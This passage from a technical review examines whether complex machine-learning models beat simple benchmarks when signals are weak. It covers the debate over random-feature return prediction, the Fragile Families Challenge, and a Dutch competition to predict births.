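In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared the real predictors with ones that cannot contain any information about the returns. For each forecast, they replaced the block of features with a block of the same length from a randomly chosen period and left the returns in place. This preserves the slow movement of the predictors but breaks their link to the returns.

With 12-month windows, the real predictors produced a Sharpe ratio at the 33rd percentile of 100 randomised runs and a lower R² than any of those runs. The Sharpe ratios hardly differed, though, because all the forecasts stayed close to the historical average. Nine tenths of the randomised runs had Sharpe ratios between 0.42 and 0.44.

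With 120-month windows, the real predictors produced a higher R² and a higher alpha relative to the market than all 100 randomised runs, although the R² still rounded to 0.00. Once Guo and colleagues controlled for the historical average, the t-statistic was 1.90, at the 74th percentile. They conclude that the model has no robust timing ability. However, the higher R² could reflect a small signal that is undetectable with only 12 months of data.

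### A weighted average of the latest returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains how the unpenalised strategy could make money without learning anything about the predictors. With far more features than observations, the forecast is a weighted sum of the 12 training returns. The weights depend on how similar each month's predictors are to the current ones. With thousands of random Fourier features, that similarity is close to a Gaussian kernel,

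exp(−2‖x − x′‖²),

where x and x′ are the predictors in the two months.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the latest months are the most similar to the current one and their returns get the largest weights. The forecast is therefore high after the market has risen, which makes the strategy a form of momentum trading. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile. If each of the 15 predictors differs by 0.1 standard deviations between two months, the similarity is 0.74, but it falls to 0.07 if each differs by 0.3. The strategy therefore takes smaller positions in turbulent periods, which is Nagel's explanation for why it sold before recessions.

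The method is a linear smoother whose weights never depend on the returns, so it can't adapt to whether rising markets in the training window tend to keep rising or to fall back. Nagel showed this by adding an artificial component that made returns tend to reverse. The model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its alpha became negative.

In another experiment, Nagel removed most of the predictive content from the 15 predictors while preserving their persistence and the timing of their volatile periods, and the strategy's alpha stayed almost the same. A rule that gives the past 12 returns linearly declining weights and divides by the predictors' volatility also accounted for most of the alpha.

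In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) reply to Nagel and other critics. Malamud and Kelly object, according to Guo and colleagues, that Nagel derived the simple rule from the complex model's results, so the rule was not an existing strategy that the complex model failed to beat. The original paper compared the model with ordinary 12-month momentum and found a significant alpha. It also found that the three fastest-changing predictors, including the previous month's return, were the most useful, and argued that slow-moving predictors were therefore not the explanation.

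The objection weakens Nagel's rule as a benchmark, but the experiment with artificial reversals needs no benchmark to show that the method would have followed the same rule in a market where that rule lost money. Guo and colleagues avoid the dispute by using an older benchmark, the plain historical average. It explains the profits of their version of the model about as well.

### The intercept and the order of averaging

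Kelly and colleagues fitted their regressions without an intercept, although neither the returns nor the features average zero within a training window. Malamud and Kelly defend this by noting that the mean monthly return is only 0.007. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions use standardised returns, whose mean of 0.16 is far from negligible. Without an intercept, the slopes have to reproduce that mean, which they can do because slow-moving features are nearly constant over 12 months.

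To test this explanation, Guo and colleagues centred the features by subtracting each feature's average over the training window, and still left out the intercept. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12 with λ = 1,000, and from 0.40 to 0.18 without a penalty.

Centred features sum to zero over the window, so adding a constant to every return does not change the fitted slopes. Dropping the intercept therefore subtracts exactly the historical average from the forecast. So the Sharpe ratios of 0.12 and 0.18 measure what the slopes alone contribute, and neither strategy has a significant alpha.

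In the original version, with uncentred features, the historical average explains less of the strategy's profits. Their correlation with the profits of the historical-average strategy is 0.50 at λ = 1,000, and the remaining alpha has a t-statistic of 1.81, just short of the usual significance threshold. After 1975 the t-statistic is 0.83.

Two other criticisms concern the 1,000 sets of random features. Kelly and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio for each set and averaged the ratios. Berk objected in 2023 that no investor could have earned this average. In 2025 Buncic averaged the forecasts first and calculated a single Sharpe ratio from the result. Nagel reports that performance then no longer rose with the number of features. Guo and colleagues add that, to get this result, Buncic also included an intercept.

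Malamud and Kelly reply that averaging the forecasts of many small models produces a complex model, since 1,000 models with two random features each use 2,000 features between them. That description is fair, but it changes the original claim. A model with two random features depends heavily on which two it draws. Averaging the forecasts removes most of this variation, whereas averaging the Sharpe ratios leaves it in each one. Part of the original rise in performance could therefore come from reducing this variation rather than from finding a more complicated relationship between predictors and returns.

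### Noisy predictors and short samples

Cartea, Jin and Shi argued in 2025 that measurement errors in the predictors limit the benefit of complexity. Their argument matters here because every random feature is a function of the same 15 measured values. An error in one of those values enters all 12,000 features, and drawing more features does not average it away. Malamud and Kelly reply that the recent criticisms in general have "little bearing" on the original theory or results.

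Also in 2025, Fallahgoul used bounds from information theory to show that the samples Kelly and colleagues used were too small for any method to learn a complex relationship. With 12,000 features and a true R² of 2% to 3%, a method would need more than 25 to 30 years of monthly data.

A simpler argument, from the algebra of linear smoothers, leads to a similar conclusion. By the comparison in the first section, a forecast whose weights on 12 returns sum to one can beat the best constant only if the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds 1/12, meaning a true R² above 7.7%. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, notes that measured R² values for returns rarely exceed 5%. A model can avoid this limit by shrinking its forecasts towards a constant, but then it uses less of any information in the 12 returns.

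In their reply, Malamud and Kelly discuss how complex models learn in small samples and the limits of that learning. They distinguish nominal complexity, the feature ratio γ, from effective complexity, which also depends on how the model uses its features. A model with low effective complexity has less variance and needs less data. But a heavy penalty can make effective complexity low whether the model has 12,000 features or 15, so under this defence, much of the benefit that the original paper attributed to the number of features comes from shrinkage.

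### How large a penalty a weak signal needs

Other researchers assume that returns contain a weak signal and ask what it takes to use it. Laguerre compares random-feature ridge regression with a forecast of zero and derives a "signal-to-noise frontier", which gives, for each penalty, the signal-to-noise ratio above which the regression has the lower error. A heavier penalty lowers this ratio. Below a minimum penalty, the regression does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is.

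Laguerre cites a 2025 result by Shen and Xiu that supports the same conclusion. When signals are weak, high-dimensional ridge regression beats a forecast of zero only if the penalty does not vanish. Shen and Xiu also found the Lasso unsuited to extracting such signals. However, the Lasso did well on a weak linear signal in Garcia and Remy's simulation, so its success may depend on whether the signal lies in a few features or is spread over many.

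The ridge model with isotropic features gives a rough idea of how large the penalty has to be. With a weak signal and a heavy penalty λ, the regression's excess risk minus that of a zero forecast is approximately

−2r²/λ + γσ²/λ².

The first term is the improvement from the signal the model learns, and the second is the error added by the noise it fits. The total is negative only if λ is greater than γσ²/(2r²), which is half the best penalty λ*. At γ = 2 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, any penalty below about 100 makes the model's forecasts worse than a forecast of zero.

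Laguerre also considers relationships that change over time, so that the signal is weaker after training. This raises the required signal-to-noise ratio, and the damage grows with the number of random features. In the simple formula, if the true coefficients halve after training, the benefit halves while the error from noise stays the same. The smallest useful penalty then doubles to λ*, the ideal penalty for the training period, so at that penalty the benefit only offsets the error from noise.

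If the signal is spread evenly over all the patterns in Laguerre's model, random-feature regression does not beat a forecast of zero at any penalty. But in the isotropic model described earlier, the best ridge penalty always yields at least a tiny improvement. One difference is that Laguerre's target can contain an unlimited number of patterns, most of which cannot be learned from a finite sample.

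Laguerre then estimated the average signal-to-noise ratio of the US equity premium and used it to set a minimum penalty. Portfolios based on the resulting forecasts did substantially better than a short-term reversal strategy, which bets that recent returns will reverse. This is evidence of a usable signal, but it doesn't show that the forecasts beat the historical average, the benchmark Guo and colleagues used.

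### Predictability that a model cannot learn

A low R² can mean that returns are unpredictable or that the sample is too small to learn how to predict them. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) calls the difference between true and measured predictability the limits-to-learning gap, and shows how to estimate a lower bound on true predictability. The method works for any estimator that is linear in the labels, and the paper tests it with up to 20,000 random features.

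When the signal is weak, ridge regression with the best penalty improves on a zero forecast by only about r⁴/(γσ²). Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05, so that someone who knew the true coefficients would have an R² of 4.8%. With twice as many features as observations, the best ridge regression would have an R² of only about 0.1%. A researcher who used that R² to judge predictability would greatly underestimate how predictable the returns are.

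Poor forecasts are therefore weaker evidence that the true slopes are zero. In the same isotropic model, with 1,000 features per observation and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, even the best penalty would improve on a zero forecast by only 0.0000001σ². Ninety years of returns are too few to detect such a small improvement, so the 12-month results of Guo and colleagues are compatible with either a weak signal or none. In both cases, a forecaster restricted to that model and those 12 months would do about as well by predicting a constant.

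## Predicting life outcomes with flexible and linear models

Social scientists also face weak signals when they try to predict individual people's futures. The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition based on a long-running survey of American families, is one test of whether flexible models help. Many teams used flexible methods but usually penalised, averaged or tuned them, so the competition shows what happens when forecasters try to avoid fitting noise.

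### The Fragile Families Challenge

The survey covers children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the birth and returned when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, adding interviews with teachers and the children. Before releasing the age-15 answers, the organisers invited other researchers to predict six of them. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

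Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families (2,121), but many values were missing. For example, only 1,165 of these families had a recorded grade point average (GPA) for the child. The organisers used an eighth of the families for a public leaderboard and kept the other three eighths for the final test. 160 teams made valid submissions.

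The score was an out-of-sample R² measured against the mean of the training outcomes, so predicting that mean scores zero. The organisers also fitted a benchmark regression, linear or logistic depending on the outcome, with four predictors an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

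The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

| Outcome at age 15 | Squared error of the training mean | R² of the best submission | Squared error of the best submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship of the household | 0.025 | 0.23 | 0.019 |
| Child's GPA | 0.425 | 0.19 | 0.344 |
| Child's grit (perseverance) | 0.253 | 0.06 | 0.238 |
| Eviction | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.185 | 0.05 | 0.176 |
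| Caregiver's layoff | 0.167 | 0.03 | 0.162 |

For GPA, which runs from 1 to 4, the typical error fell from 0.65 to 0.59 grade points. Salganik and colleagues show the benchmark's scores only as lines on a chart, but they describe the best submissions as "only somewhat better" than the benchmark. The benchmark beat many submissions. The winner's score is slightly too favorable because the winner was chosen from 160 entries using the same families on which its score was calculated.

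Beating the mean was hard for some outcomes. At least 100 of the 160 submissions beat it for GPA, but fewer than 50 did for layoff or for job training. Some of the others made no prediction for the outcome in question, because teams could choose which outcomes to predict.

### How the winners used flexible models

Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2018), who came first for GPA, grit and layoff, explain their approach in *Winning Models for GPA, Grit, and Layoff in the Fragile Families Challenge*. Once they had given each possible answer to a categorical question its own yes-or-no variable, they had almost 25,000 features. They fitted three kinds of model:

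- An elastic net, which is a linear regression whose penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They used it only for the three continuous outcomes.
- Random forests, which they fitted to a much smaller set of features that looked informative about the outcome.
- Gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. These used nearly all the features and were the team's best single model.

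They chose the settings by cross-validation and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to models that ranked higher on the leaderboard. Leaderboard scores predicted performance on the final test well, but training error did not.

Each of these methods reduces to the trivial predictor at an extreme setting. An elastic net with a large enough penalty predicts the training mean, and a forest whose trees never split does almost the same. Boosting starts from a constant and moves away from it with each tree. Scores on held-out families then determine how far each model moves from a constant prediction, much as cross-validation pulled the equity-premium forecasts towards the historical average and early stopping limited the variance of neural networks.

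The formula for the size of a forecast, from the section on exchange rates, shows how much this matters. If forecasts are the right size and have a correlation of r with the outcome, their R² is r². For layoff, an R² of 0.03 corresponds to a correlation of 0.17. If the same forecasts were stretched until they varied as much as the outcome, their R² would be −0.65. For GPA, it would be −0.13.

### Three explanations for the small gains

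Chance may determine much of what happens to a family. The survey may also include too few families to learn from so many predictors, lack the predictors that matter, or measure them badly.

The scores alone cannot separate these explanations. If the outcome is scaled to have variance 1 and the regression function accounts for a share S of that variance, the noise variance σ² is 1 − S, and a model's R² is S minus its excess risk. An R² of 0.19 for GPA could mean that S is 0.19 and the winning models captured all of it, or that S is 0.5 and their excess risk was 0.31. A shortage of cases raises the excess risk. Chance raises σ², and so do missing predictors, because the regression function uses only the inputs the forecaster has.

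In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) split the error the same way, calling σ² the irreducible error and the excess risk the learning error. Adding cases reduces only the learning error. Adding predictors reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because there is more to estimate.

They imagine an expert who cuts the 12,942 features to 1,000 and allows interactions only between pairs. A linear model would still have 500,500 coefficients. Even without the interactions, ordinary least squares would predict poorly, because with 1,000 features and 1,165 GPAs the Gaussian formula gives an excess risk of about 6σ². With ten coefficients, the excess risk is less than 1% of σ², which helps explain why such a small benchmark model was hard to beat.

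*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to any fixed division into reducible and irreducible error, because researchers keep eliminating some kinds of error, some faster than others. Lundberg and colleagues allow for this by defining irreducible error relative to a given outcome and set of predictors, so a better survey can lower it.

#### Agreement between teams

Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the actual outcomes. Combining submissions hardly improved accuracy. Prediction error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

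Heavy shrinkage would also produce this pattern, so the pattern does not show that chance is the main cause. If every team predicted the training mean, their predictions would agree perfectly however predictable the outcome was. The table implies that about 6% of families experienced eviction. Giving every family a probability of 6% produces a squared error of 0.88 for an evicted family and 0.004 for any other. The submissions' errors for eviction, layoff and job training were also large where the event happened and small where it did not.

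#### Interviews with forty families

To find out why predictions of GPA failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's prediction, and they chose only children outside the training data. Three of the cases illustrate different sources of irreducible error:

- Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he worked from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades later recovered. A survey at age nine could not have recorded this.
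- Lola had a predicted GPA of 3.04 and reported 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning during a difficult period, and her grandparents had helped her into a better school. The survey had no measure of this network.
- Hennessey had a predicted GPA of 2.71 and reported 1.25. At age nine she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers, but the relationship was far worse than that answer conveyed.

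*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, also suggests that the six years between the predictors and the outcomes may have made these lives inherently unpredictable.

The interviews suggest plausible causes of the errors but do not show how much each contributes. Nobody can divide one child's error into noise and learning error without knowing the regression function, and people can often find a reason for a bad school term afterwards. More informatively, Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra predictors that they thought would have greatly improved accuracy, so a few more survey questions would probably not have been enough.

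### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Dutch competition that had enough data to test directly whether a shortage of cases was the problem. In the competition, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to try to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

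In one version, they used a survey that asked people whether and when they intended to have children but had only 987 training cases with known outcomes. In the other, a smaller group used government registers, which had about four million training cases but no record of intentions.

The organisers scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of predicted births that happened and the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect forecast scores one. The first row of the table follows from the birth rates, which were 22% in the survey sample and 15% in the registers.

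| Forecast | F1, survey | F1, registers |
|---|---|---|
| A birth for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Logistic regression on basic demographics | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on stated intentions | 0.64 | – |
| Best submission | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

Gradient-boosted trees won both versions. The best F1 scores are about three times those of the demographic regression, but this ratio exaggerates the gain from flexibility. The regression predicted a birth only when its estimated probability was above one half, which is a high threshold for an uncommon event. Several teams instead tuned the threshold to raise F1. Predicting a birth for everyone also gives a higher F1 than the regression.

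A forecast can also score well on F1 but gain little under squared loss. The best register model correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who did not. If its predictions are treated as probabilities of one or zero, their squared error is about 0.13, the same as giving everyone a probability of 15%. The model's underlying probabilities would presumably score better.

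The regression on intentions is the more demanding benchmark. It used a single variable, and only 38% of the survey submissions beat it.

#### Testing the explanations

When Sivak and colleagues cut the register training sample to the size of the survey's, the best model's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.50. Beyond about 100,000 cases, extra data added little. Having too few cases therefore reduces accuracy at sample sizes like that of the Fragile Families study, but even four million cases did not make births easy to predict. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, conclude that sample size is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy.

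A learning curve that levels off suggests that little variance remains, but the remaining error can still include bias as well as noise, because more data does not always remove a method's bias. Two very different models, a Transformer trained on sequences of life events and a fine-tuned language model, both reached 0.57 on the registers. A bias peculiar to decision trees is therefore unlikely to explain the remaining error, though all the methods could share some other bias.

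The evidence for missing predictors is clearer. On the same group of people, the best register model had a mean squared error 0.03 higher than the best survey model's, even though the register model was trained on a far larger sample. That difference is substantial, since always predicting the survey's birth rate of 22% gives an error of about 0.17. When Sivak and colleagues removed stated intentions from two of the survey models, accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the register model's predictions to the best survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the cases where both were available, so each source held some information that the other lacked.

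To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck. Those who had a partner and intended to have a child tried to conceive. Chance then determined how long conception took and whether the pregnancy led to a birth, with odds that depended on age. A few people who had a partner but did not intend to have a child also had one by chance, through failed contraception. The researchers fitted a logistic regression on all three characteristics, and its score is the ceiling in the table. The ceiling is a range because the score depends on whether failed contraception accounts for 1% or 17% of births.

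The best submissions fall well short of this ceiling, so the biology of reproduction cannot explain all of their error. But in the simulation, people never changed their minds, partners always agreed about having a child, and couples who wanted one never stopped trying. Real couples separate, lose jobs and reconsider, and nobody can foresee all of this three years ahead, so the true ceiling is probably lower, though by an unknown amount.

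### Why this does not measure the variance of interpolation

The Fragile Families Challenge shows how flexible models perform when careful forecasters tune them. When the predictors carry little signal, tuning pulls the model's predictions close to the training mean, so the model does little better or worse than predicting the mean. The scores for layoff, eviction and job training fit this pattern.

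These scores do not measure how much noise the same methods would pass on to their predictions without tuning. Every team trained on the same families, so the scores do not measure how the predictions would change with a new sample either. The best scores also come from submissions selected for their low error on new families, which favours models that avoided fitting noise.

Some teams' models came close to interpolating, with a training R² near one, and their R² on the holdout families typically dropped close to zero. That is still much better than the nearest-neighbour rule would do on a target of pure noise, where its R² would be about −1. But the comparison covers only submissions with a holdout R² above zero, which excludes the least accurate ones. A high training R² also doesn't show which method a team used, because a random forest can fit its training labels closely while averaging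 away most of their noise, as in Nikolaou's classification experiment.

An experimenter could measure the amplification of label noise directly by shuffling the outcomes at random among the families in the same survey. Shuffling makes the mean the best predictor but keeps the 12,942 real variables, with their correlations and missing values. The experimenter could then grow boosted trees until they fitted every shuffled training outcome. The excess risk would be almost entirely variance, and a second run with tuned settings would show how much of it tuning removes.
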